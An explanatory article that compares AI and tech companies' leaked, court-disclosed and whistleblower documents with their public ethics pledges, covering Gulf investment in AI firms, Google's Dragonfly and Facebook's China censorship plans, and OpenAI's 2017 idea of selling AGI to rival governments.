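# Leaked messages from AI companies about authoritarian governments, and how the companies' ethics compare with their business

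## How internal messages become public, and what AI companies promise

AI companies publish mission statements, ethical principles and rules about what customers, including governments, may do with their products. In private, their executives and staff also discuss governments as investors, customers and rivals. Some of those private messages, along with contracts and memos, have become public through leaks, lawsuits, public-records requests and whistleblower complaints, so anyone can now compare them with the companies' published promises. The comparison matters especially when the government is authoritarian, because the people living under it have few ways to object.

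An early example from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, concerns openness rather than foreign governments. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit on December 11, 2015, with an announcement, quoted that day by Fortune (2015), that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Three weeks later the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another co-founder and an early funder, that as OpenAI got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open" and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the full text, which the online archive Internal Tech Emails reproduces, he added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk's full reply was "Yup".

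Strictly, nobody broke a promise in that exchange. OpenAI had said it would encourage publication, but had not committed to publishing everything, and Sutskever explained that to him "open" meant everyone should share in the benefits. But one of the founders saw the openness as temporary and partly as a way to hire researchers, which someone who joined in 2016 because of the announcement would probably have wanted to know.

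### Four routes to publication

After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) responded with a blog post that quoted the Sutskever email to show that Musk had accepted less openness. The quoted words were genuine, but in the body of the post OpenAI replaced the parenthesis about recruitment, the part least flattering to the company, with an ellipsis. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted the parenthesis, and the email later appeared among the documents of the 2026 trial. In December 2024 OpenAI published a second selection to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. A popular compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, puts the company's selections and the emails from the court case in one place, so readers who want to know who picked a given message, and why, have to check.

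Companies occasionally publish their own emails to win an argument, but internal messages more often become public in one of four other ways, each of which leaves out something different.

A leak is an internal document or message that someone gives to outsiders without the company's permission. Anthropic's 2025 memo on taking Gulf money became public this way. The leaker decides what to hand over, and the journalist decides what to print. News outlets often withhold the full text because small differences in wording or formatting can identify a source, so the public may see only a few sentences of a memo several pages long. Some companies then confirm the document, some complain that context is missing, and some decline to comment, which doesn't show whether the document is authentic.

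Court disclosure, in which a lawsuit makes internal material public, offers much stronger evidence that the material is authentic. In American civil cases each side has to give the other its relevant records, and what the lawyers file or show at trial usually becomes public unless the judge seals it. The people who wrote the messages may have to explain them under oath. Lawyers select the material that helps their case, but the other side can restore what they left out. Disclosure depends on somebody suing, though, and a company that settles early may disclose nothing. Musk's "Yup" took eight years to become public, and it did so because the founders had fallen out.

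Public-records requests cover only files the government holds. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for records, and the agency can black out trade secrets, personal details and classified material before releasing them. These requests usually produce contracts or exchanges with officials, including some of the evidence on American military contracts, and hardly ever what employees wrote to one another. Because the agency itself releases the documents, the company doesn't need to confirm that they are real. Requests are a much weaker source on some foreign governments. *United Arab Emirates* (2026), from Freedom House, an American nonprofit that scores political rights and civil liberties, gives that country 0 out of 4 for government openness and transparency. Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026) gives Qatar 1 out of 4. An AI company's contract with either state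 will most likely have to come from the company's side.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing, whether internally, to an authority or to the press. Unlike a leak, a formal complaint to an authority makes an accusation, and the insider, often with a lawyer, chooses the facts and attaches supporting documents. Lying to a US federal agency is a crime, so a signed complaint carries some weight that an anonymous tip lacks, but it still presents only one side of a dispute. Agencies often keep complaints confidential, so the public tends to learn of one only when the whistleblower, a legislator or a reporter releases it, sometimes without the attachments.

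It helps to know who selected such a document, whether the full text is available and whether the company has confirmed it. Even a complete, confirmed document may prove little. An employee's suggestion in a chat is weaker evidence of company policy than a chief executive's memo to all staff, and a memo is weaker evidence than a signed contract. Sutskever's email is good evidence of what he thought in January 2016 and of what Musk would tolerate, but OpenAI's subsequent publishing record is a better guide to what it would publish.

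### Which governments are authoritarian

An authoritarian government is one that its citizens cannot remove in free and fair elections. Two indices are useful for deciding which governments fit.

The first comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks country experts, typically five or more per question, to score hundreds of features of a political system. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses those scores to sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but the elections, or the freedoms of speech and association around them, fall short of a democratic minimum. An electoral democracy meets that minimum. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the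 executive. Both kinds of autocracy are authoritarian in the sense above.

The second index, Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for a maximum of 100, and labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. The scores measure the rights people have in practice, which armed groups as well as governments can damage, so "Not Free" is a good proxy for "authoritarian" but not a synonym. Both editions cover 2025.

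| Country | V-Dem regime type | Freedom House score and status |
|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 9, Not Free |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 12, Not Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 18, Not Free |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 25, Not Free |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 73, Free |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 81, Free |

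The indices agree that the first five governments are authoritarian and the last two are not, but they disagree about the order. V-Dem puts Russia in a higher category than Qatar because Russia holds multiparty elections for its executive, though unfair ones. Freedom House gives Qatar about twice Russia's score, and Qatar's points for civil liberties alone (18) exceed Russia's total. Which of the two is "more authoritarian" depends on whether one judges by how the ruler came to power or by how people live. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* describes a clearer case, since Saudis elect no national officials and have very few civil liberties.

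The indexes disagree more sharply about the United States. Its V-Dem liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, and it lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Freedom House lowered the country's score by 3 points on a 100-point scale. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the indexes measure and how much weight each part gets. According to V-Dem's steering committee, the big falls were in constraints on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression, while the election indicators still describe the 2024 vote because experts score them only in election years. Freedom House gives American congressional elections full marks, 4 out of 4. V-Dem's committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 around its estimate, and Nord and colleagues mark both the United States and Israel as countries that might belong one category higher.

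The Polity Project, an older index mentioned in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, is an outlier. In 2020 it lowered the United States to a score too low for a democracy, and in a January 2025 update it wrote that the country "is no longer considered a democracy", though the project has lacked steady funding and no longer updates every year. Pew also notes that some academics reject ratings of this kind and others defend them. The situation may have changed since then. In a notice dated November 12, 2026 on *Explore the Map*, Freedom House announced a quarterly tracker of American democracy and reported "serious concerns".

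The score of 73 in Freedom House's *Israel* covers Israel alone. Freedom House rates the occupied territories separately, and both are Not Free, with a score of 22 in *West Bank* and 2 in *Gaza Strip*. V-Dem codes both territories as autocracies. Israeli citizens can vote their government out, but Palestinians in the West Bank live under that government's military occupation and have no vote in its elections, so the label "democracy" is of very little use in assessing a contract that affects them.

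The choice of index matters more outside these seven countries. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies, while Freedom House labels only 59 countries Not Free. V-Dem classifies India and Hungary as electoral autocracies, but Freedom House rates them Partly Free. A company that promised to refuse authoritarian customers would have to say whether that included India.

### Taking money, selling services, building data centers

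An AI company can have three kinds of relationship with an authoritarian state. It can accept investment from the state, which makes the state a part-owner. It can sell the state a service, so that officials use its models, perhaps to translate forms or to search intercepted messages. Or it can build infrastructure, chiefly data centers, on the state's territory, where the local authorities can physically reach the chips. People often answer a criticism of one relationship with facts about another, for example by saying that a company doesn't sell to a state when the question was why it took the state's investment.

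The three arrangements also carry different dangers. A small shareholder cannot order a company to do anything, but it can have considerable influence if the company wants its money in the next funding round. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on computing at $1.25 billion a month or more, which gives the company a reason not to offend a fund that helps to pay for it. A service contract gives the customer a capability directly, but if the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can quickly cut off access. A data center is the hardest of the three to undo because it takes years to build and cannot be moved. If it also stores a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who steals them once can keep the model permanently.

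The UAE appears in all three roles, often through Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its national security adviser and a brother of its president. He chairs both MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm with stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that partners with OpenAI. Semafor reported that G42 and Mubadala, a state-owned investment fund, launched MGX in 2024. G42 has outside shareholders (Microsoft bought a minority stake in 2024), and MGX may well pick its investments for the returns. But seven hereditary rulers hold final authority in the UAE, Abu Dhabi's first among them, and it is hard to see how an outsider could tell Tahnoon's business decisions from the state's.

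Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The fund belongs to a state whose emir, according to Freedom House, holds all executive and legislative authority, so no parliament could overrule him on what it buys. Saudi money has also reached xAI through Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

Owning a stake in a company is far from controlling it. Anthropic, which had at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national-security grounds, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in the round that Semafor described. MGX and the other investors in that round therefore bought less than 7% of the company between them.

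### Which promises anyone can enforce

AI companies usually make promises in mission statements, ethical principles, usage policies, contract terms and corporate charters, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest by who can enforce them. Securities or consumer-protection law can sometimes apply to the weaker ones too.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity". Humanity cannot sue to enforce this mission, and the wording is broad enough to fit nearly any product. In its 2024 post about Musk, OpenAI cited as examples of the mission at work Albania's preparations to join the European Union and cheaper advice for farmers in Kenya and India.

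Ethical principles are usually more specific. If a company lists applications that it will not pursue, employees and reporters can point out when it pursues one. This puts pressure on the company but can't force it to comply, and the company can rewrite the list whenever it likes.

A company enforces its own usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The policy binds customers, but the company can change the rules or grant exceptions. It can also enforce them only to the extent that it can see what customers are doing, and it may not see much on a government's classified network.

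Courts generally enforce a contract term only for the parties who signed the contract. When the customer is a government, the people it watches with the model have usually signed nothing and so cannot sue. The wording of the term also matters. A term that permits "any lawful use" lets an authoritarian government do whatever is legal under laws it writes itself.

The corporate charter, which creates a company and states its purpose, is the strongest of the five. Directors have legal duties under it, and changing it takes formal steps. Depending on the type of company, a state attorney general or some shareholders can sue over a breach, but the general public cannot.

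Musk's lawsuit tested whether a promise at the bottom of this ranking could have the same force as one at the top. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the question was whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for its stated purpose, and whether OpenAI's restructuring had violated it. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money came without conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". As much as $150 billion was at stake, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury, whose verdict was advisory, found that Musk had sued too late because he had known of the conduct for more than three years. His case failed on timing, leaving open whether a founder's emails can bind an AI company to its mission.

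## Google and Facebook: censored products planned for China

Years before AI companies sought money from the Gulf, Google and Facebook each tried to enter China, a closed autocracy that blocked both companies' main services. To operate there, they would have had to censor content and probably hand over users' data. Google built a search app, code-named Dragonfly, which became public through leaks in 2018. Facebook, now called Meta, worked on censorship software for the Chinese market. Much of the detail about that software comes from one whistleblower, Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom an arbitrator has since ordered to stop criticizing the company. Neither product launched in mainland China.

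### What Dragonfly would have blocked and recorded

Google had already run a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010. At a congressional hearing in 2006, Representative Chris Smith called the company "evil's accomplice", a play on its motto, "don't be evil". When Google withdrew in 2010, it cited hacking of its systems and limits on speech, and wrote that it "could no longer continue censoring our results". It did not promise to stay out of China, but many employees took the withdrawal as a statement of its values.

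On August 1, 2018, The Intercept, an American investigative news site, reported that Google had been working on a return to China since the spring of 2017. Its reporters had seen documents marked "Google confidential" and spoken to an anonymous insider. Google had built an Android app and demonstrated it to the Chinese government, and could launch it within six to nine months if officials approved.

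Google's planned search app for China would automatically identify websites blocked by the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter, and remove them from the first page of results. The documents gave the BBC and Wikipedia as examples. A notice would tell users that some results might be missing "due to statutory requirements". For certain words and phrases, the app would return no results. Google would also apply its blacklists to image search, spell check and suggested searches, where the censorship would be much harder to notice. The banned subjects included human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest.

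Later leaks described what the app would record. *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*, MacSurfer's summary of The Intercept's reporting, says that Google planned to link searches to users' phone numbers. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over the project, told a Senate committee in a September 2018 letter that a prototype would have let employees of Google's Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number.

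Recording searches under users' phone numbers was arguably worse than blocking them, because people could go to prison for what they had searched. Ron Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, an internet research group at the University of Toronto, told The Intercept that companies in China must be ready to give security agencies user data on request. Google's good intentions would have done little to protect users once their data was in the country.

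### How Google treated its own reviewers

Google normally has specialists review a product for privacy risks before launch. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company, was responsible for Dragonfly's review. He warned that the Chinese authorities could target people who had searched Google for banned information. Four people who had worked on the project told The Intercept (2018) that Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's China operations, did not think the warning justified changing the plan. They said Beaumont and other executives then kept privacy and security staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline the review.

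Zunger was one of the four and spoke on the record, which makes this account stronger than one from anonymous sources alone. Google disputed it, and the denial that executives had sidelined reviewers came from Caesar Sengupta, a vice president who had helped lead Dragonfly, according to *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project* (Gallagher, 2018), a set of notes by the reporter who broke the story.

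A second dispute did more damage to the project. Google owned 265.com, a Beijing-based web directory that people in China could open freely, unlike Google's own search page. Dragonfly's engineers used visitors' queries on the site to see what people in China searched for, then built their blacklists by checking which of the resulting websites the Great Firewall blocked. The Intercept (2018) reported that nobody had told the privacy team about this use of the data. The team complained when it found out, and Google shut down the analysis. *Google's secret China project "effectively ended" after internal confrontation* (Gallagher, 2018) described the loss as close to fatal, because the engineers had no comparable sample of what people in mainland China search for.

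### Staff protest and what executives told Congress

Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly before the leak. Within about two weeks of it, about 1,400 employees had signed an internal letter asking for enough information to make ethical decisions about their work. Poulson left at the end of August and was one of about five people reported to have resigned over the project by mid-September.

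In November a group of Google employees published an open letter. Morris (2018), in *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China*, counted 36 names on it, including some senior engineers, and hundreds more signed in the following days. The employees wrote that many of them had taken their jobs believing that Google put its values above its profits, and they cited its earlier position on Chinese censorship. Someone who joined OpenAI for its openness might have made much the same complaint after reading Sutskever's email.

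Google's public statements about timing were vaguer than its internal ones. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in August 2018 that the plans were in the early stages. By October, leaked material showed a plan to launch within nine months, according to The Drum's *Google had planned to launch censored search product in China* (2018). Ben Gomes, the head of search, had discussed that schedule with Dragonfly's staff in July and told them to be ready in case "suddenly the world changes". In September he told the BBC that Google had done only "some exploration". The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* compared his July remarks with Google's public statements. The private and public accounts don't strictly conflict, since a team can prepare for a launch that executives haven't approved, but someone who heard only the BBC interview would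 not have guessed that a working app existed.

Google gave Congress similarly careful answers. Keith Enright, its chief privacy officer, confirmed to a Senate committee in September 2018 that Project Dragonfly existed but said he was not clear on its scope, which was odd given his role. On December 11 Pichai told the House Judiciary Committee that Google had no plans "right now" to launch search in China, and that more than 100 people had worked on the idea at one point. The Intercept's sources had put the number at about 300.

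Six days after Pichai testified, The Intercept reported that Dragonfly had effectively ended. Some employees doubted this, and in early 2019 they found hundreds of new changes to the project's code. Google denied that work was continuing. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a policy executive, told a Senate hearing that Google had "terminated" Dragonfly.

### Whether Google's AI Principles covered a search engine

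Google published its AI Principles on June 7, 2018, when Dragonfly was more than a year old and still secret. It wrote them after employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. The principles listed applications Google said it would not pursue, including "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

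A lawyer for Google could have argued that neither clause applied. The principles governed AI, and checking a query against a blacklist takes no machine learning. But Google's ranking, image search and suggestions did use machine learning, and the company planned to build the blacklists into some of those features. The surveillance clause fits the phone-number prototype better than it fits the blocking. Even there, Google could have replied that every search engine keeps records, that it would be collecting them to run a service, and that somebody else would be doing any surveillance.

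The human-rights clause depended on the word "purpose". Google described Dragonfly's purpose as giving people information. Pichai said in October 2018 that the company had found it could answer well over 99% of queries in China, and he gave medical searches as a case where users would get better results than they already had. This is the best argument for the project, and a reasonable one, since somebody looking for a cancer treatment benefits from a better search engine even if searches about Tiananmen Square are censored. But the percentage counts every query equally, and the remaining queries would have been those for which the right to seek information matters most. Censoring them was also a condition of operating in China. On an ordinary reading, the clause should have stopped Dragonfly, or at least forced executives to explain in writing why it didn't. The employees who signed the August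 letter concluded that the principles alone were not enough, because the project had continued with them in place.

Google had another commitment that fitted the case more closely, because it applied whether or not a blacklist counts as AI. Google was a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, set up in 2008, whose member companies pledge to protect users' free expression and privacy when governments demand censorship or data. Facebook joined in 2013.

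On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including the clauses on weapons, surveillance and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, citing a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national security. The new version calls for Google's oversight and due diligence to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but no longer bans applications that violate them.

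Human Rights Watch criticized Google for abandoning its own red lines, and argued that this showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Google's stated reason, competition between democracies and their rivals, explains only part of the deletion. It might justify dropping the ban on weapons work. But the surveillance clause covered only surveillance that breaks international norms, so keeping it would not have disadvantaged a democracy that followed those norms.

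### What is documented about Facebook's plans

The Chinese government has blocked Facebook since 2009. In November 2016, The New York Times reported that the company had built software to keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places. A partner, probably a Chinese company, would have decided which posts to hide. Wynn-Williams's disclosures expanded on that report, as Engadget noted in *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool*.

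Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked on Facebook's global policy from 2011 until the company fired her in August 2017. In April 2024 she filed a 78-page complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that oversees what companies tell investors. It covered the censorship system, possible Chinese access to user data, and what she called false testimony to Congress. The Washington Post reviewed the complaint and reported on it in March 2025, the same month she published a memoir, *Careless People*. In June 2026 she sued Meta.

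In the lawsuit, *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) quotes an internal Facebook document on the risks of the China plan. Facebook staff expected public condemnation over "censorship and user data practices" and noted that employees would be responsible for "user data responses that could lead to death, torture and incarceration". They also listed the risk that a leak by an employee might "highlight differences in what we say to the public vs what we do".

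Those are fragments that her lawyers selected, and the complaint gives neither the author nor the date of the document. A careful company ought to list the risks before making a decision, so the list doesn't prove that Facebook accepted them. If the quotations are accurate, people inside Facebook understood what Chinese data requests could lead to, and they evidently knew that the public and private accounts differed.

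Meta told the BBC, in a statement quoted by TipRanks, that its interest was "no secret" and that "we ultimately opted not to go through with the ideas we'd explored".

### What rests on Wynn-Williams's word

On April 9, 2025, Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee and accused Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, of presenting himself as a champion of free speech while working "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools (Adams, 2025, *Facebook Worked 'Hand in Glove' With China, Ex-Executive Tells Senate Panel*). She had used the same phrase to the BBC a month earlier, when she also said that Zuckerberg had considered hiding viral posts until Chinese officials had checked them (Fortune, 2025).

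Her most serious claim was that Facebook had put one tool into use. *Facebook's Zuckerberg oversaw censorship tool for China* (Radio Free Asia, 2025) reports her testimony that any post with more than 10,000 views went automatically to a "chief editor" for review, and that Facebook used this system in Hong Kong and Taiwan. If this is true, Facebook applied a censorship mechanism designed for Beijing to users in a democracy. She testified under oath, so the claim carries more weight than a passage in a memoir, but none of the internal wording quoted in her lawsuit confirms it.

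She also told the senators that Facebook had helped China advance in AI by briefing officials on new technology, and she linked the briefings to Chinese military research that used Llama, Meta's AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) included Meta's reply that her claims were false. The link to the military research looks weak, because Meta had put Llama online for people to download and Chinese researchers could have used it without any briefing.

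Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire who criticized the Communist Party from the United States, lost his Facebook account in 2017. In the lawsuit, Wynn-Williams says Chinese officials had told Facebook that its handling of Guo would affect its chances of entering China. Facebook said at the time that he had posted other people's personal information. Both could be true, and Meta holds the files that would show which consideration decided the matter.

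Some caution about her account is also reasonable, because she may depend on documents or colleagues for events before 2017. By her account, she took charge of China policy only in January of that year, temporarily, and Facebook fired her that August. She says the company fired her in retaliation after she complained of sexual harassment. Meta says it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation found her allegations misleading and unfounded. Her grievance is a reason to give the documents more weight than her reading of people's motives, though it doesn't mean she is wrong.

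### The order silencing Wynn-Williams

Meta filed a claim against her on March 7, 2025, four days before the book's American publication date. The claim relied on her 2017 severance agreement, in which she had promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and had agreed to settle disputes by private arbitration. Meta never sued her for defamation, which would have required a court to consider whether the book was true.

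On March 12, an emergency arbitrator barred Wynn-Williams from promoting her book and from making critical comments about Meta, whether or not she believed they were true, with exceptions for what the severance agreement allowed. She did not take part in the hearing and says Meta sent notice of it to a dead email address. The arbitrator had no power over her publisher, which hadn't signed the agreement, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. He made no finding on whether the book was accurate, but Meta's spokesman Andy Stone wrongly posted that the ruling "affirms" that the "false and defamatory book should never have been published".

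At the end of March the arbitrator refused to lift the order and suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators. She testified formally before the Senate nine days later.

In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff from discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams says she relied on that promise when she decided to publish. It arguably covers her account of harassment but is harder to apply to her account of China policy, so Meta could keep the promise as worded and still try to silence her about China.

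Meta is asking for $50,000 for each breach of the agreement, and in March 2026 it requested another $1,500 for each alleged violation of the order. The alleged violations took place at public events where she says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book. One of Meta's lawyers attended an event and took photographs. On May 31, 2026, she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, without speaking. Meta asked for sanctions over that too, because the other panelists were critics of the company.

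She filed her lawsuit on June 25, 2026, in federal court in California. She asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026), a statement from one of her law firms. Meta told the Associated Press that she was using the courts "to sell books"; *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the full statement. At a hearing in August, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitration when she took a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. On December 4, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described her as under the order.

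### Why neither product launched

The leak set off protests among Google's staff, which certainly mattered. The engineers lost the data they were using to build the blacklists because the privacy team complained. The protesters also had support in Washington, where Vice President Mike Pence called on Google in October 2018 to end the project and members of both parties questioned its executives.

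Google had never received permission to launch. The Intercept's first report said the trade war between the United States and China had slowed approval, and in July, before any protest, Gomes was telling his team that nobody could predict the timing. The employees stopped a project that Beijing had already stalled. This was a smaller victory than some accounts suggest, but still a real one, because without the leak Google would most likely have had a finished app ready when relations improved.

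The Times reported in 2016 that several Facebook employees who had worked on the suppression tool had left, but no mass protest followed. In July 2018 a Chinese business registry listed a new Facebook subsidiary in Hangzhou, but the entry disappeared within about a day. In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, Zuckerberg said he had worked hard to get Facebook into China, but the two sides could never agree on terms, "and they never let us in". Meta later said it "opted not to go through with" its ideas, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's account.

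## OpenAI's 2017 idea of making governments compete to fund it

Google and Facebook wanted to reach users in China and were prepared to build what its government required. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders instead discussed having authoritarian states as customers for AGI, which the company had not yet built. People inside the company called the idea the "countries plan". It became public through former employees' recollections and documents that reporters saw, and the people involved still disagree about what OpenAI's leaders intended.

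### Hedley's proposal and Brockman's

OpenAI was then a small nonprofit with an expensive goal. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told Elon Musk in 2015 that the project might need up to a billion dollars, according to the reporter Andrew Marantz in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), a podcast interview transcript. That estimate turned out to be far too low.

In the fall of 2017 Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher and now head of its rival Anthropic, hired Page Hedley as an ethics and policy adviser. Hedley gave the leadership a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race. The Wall Street Journal's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* described the proposal in March 2026: OpenAI would coordinate between AI companies, and eventually between those companies and the US government, to create an international regime for advanced AI. Marantz said the model was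 the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. That plan failed because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept it.

The presentation gave Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, the Journal reported, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, "so as not to destabilize the world order". Those are the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so two of the five customers would have been authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China would amount to treason, and he considered quitting.

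The New Yorker published a harsher version in April 2026. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could make money by setting world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, possibly through a bidding war. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, called it "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding" and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

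Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that OpenAI dropped the idea months later, after some employees had talked of quitting. Hedley thought Altman was swayed more by the prospect of losing staff than by the argument that the plan might start a war between great powers.

The Journal and The New Yorker describe different plans. If OpenAI sold AGI to all five powers on equal terms, none of them would have to fear being the one without it, which fits the reason Brockman gave. In a bidding war, governments would pay because of that fear.

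### What the accounts rest on

The New Yorker said it had reviewed documents from the time, and that the plan was real and popular with executives. Sutskever's 2016 email about openness is public in full, but neither PC Gamer nor Landymore quotes these documents, so it is hard to tell from their coverage whether the documents mention a bidding war or only a sale to governments.

Most of the detail comes from interviews given more than eight years after the events. The Journal's reporter, Keach Hagey, relied on current and former employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. Accounts differ on small details. PC Gamer describes Clark as OpenAI's policy director at the time of the discussions, but in written testimony to a House subcommittee, Clark (2018) gave his title as Strategy and Communications Director.

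Clark and Amodei both work for Anthropic, which benefits if OpenAI looks reckless. PC Gamer identifies Hedley only as a former OpenAI adviser. The most quotable lines are Hedley's, and they are easy to misattribute. He summed up Brockman's apparent reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?", but Brockman may never have said it. The line about selling the technology to Putin is also Hedley's own description of a premise that he says the others didn't dispute.

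OpenAI called The New Yorker's characterization "ridiculous". It said at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks for encouraging nations to cooperate, and that nobody took such a plan seriously. Brockman also denies that he meant to auction AGI to hostile powers, and remembers something more collaborative. But Marantz said basically everyone in the room agrees that some version of the discussion happened, and that OpenAI had apparently pitched the idea to at least one investor.

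The Journal gives OpenAI some support, since it too reported that people only "briefly batted around" the idea. But employees don't usually consider resigning over a passing remark, though they might if a co-founder made it and seemed serious. It seems safe to believe that Brockman proposed selling AGI to a group of governments that included Russia and China. It is much less certain whether he wanted them to bid against each other. Marantz himself stressed that the discussions were hypothetical and that OpenAI never sold AI to Putin or to China's leader, Xi Jinping.

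In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that year, gave an earlier account. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's leaders had once planned "to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war" between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He said he had heard this from several people, though not while he worked at OpenAI, and added, "I haven't seen the memo."

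Aschenbrenner's account is second-hand, and he had a grievance. He said OpenAI fired him for leaking after he had warned about Chinese espionage, according to Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. OpenAI replied in general terms that it disagreed with his description of its work. He spoke almost two years before the Journal and The New Yorker published, so he can't have taken the story from them, and his mention of a memo fits the later report of documents. But his sources may have been the same people who later spoke to those reporters, in which case his account adds less evidence than an independent one would. The same caution applies to The Atlantic, which also described a plan involving the United States, China and Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026).

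Aschenbrenner brought up the story while arguing against building AI data centers in the Middle East, where OpenAI later made deals. He was suspicious of the claim that Gulf states would turn to China if American companies refused them, because it reminded him of the bidding war, in which each customer is told that somebody worse will buy if it doesn't.

### Why both governments would pay

In the original prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies the game to the race to build AGI, while Clark applied it to funding AGI.

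Suppose OpenAI offers AGI to two rival governments at a price of 2 each. If only one government buys it, that government gains an advantage worth 5 and its rival loses 5. If both buy it, the advantages cancel out. If neither pays, OpenAI can't afford to build it and nothing changes. The units are arbitrary, and only the order of the outcomes matters.

| | B refuses | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
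| **A pays** | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B refuses, A gains 3 by paying (the advantage of 5 minus the price of 2) and 0 by refusing. If B pays, A loses 2 by paying and 5 by refusing. Paying is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both pay, OpenAI collects 4, and each government ends up 2 worse off than if both had refused.

More generally, each government will pay as long as the price is lower than both the gain from having AGI alone and the loss from being the only one without it. In this example, OpenAI could charge each government almost 5, and neither would gain an advantage over the other. Each would be paying only to protect itself from what OpenAI would otherwise sell to its rival, which is why Clark said that refusing to fund the company became dangerous.

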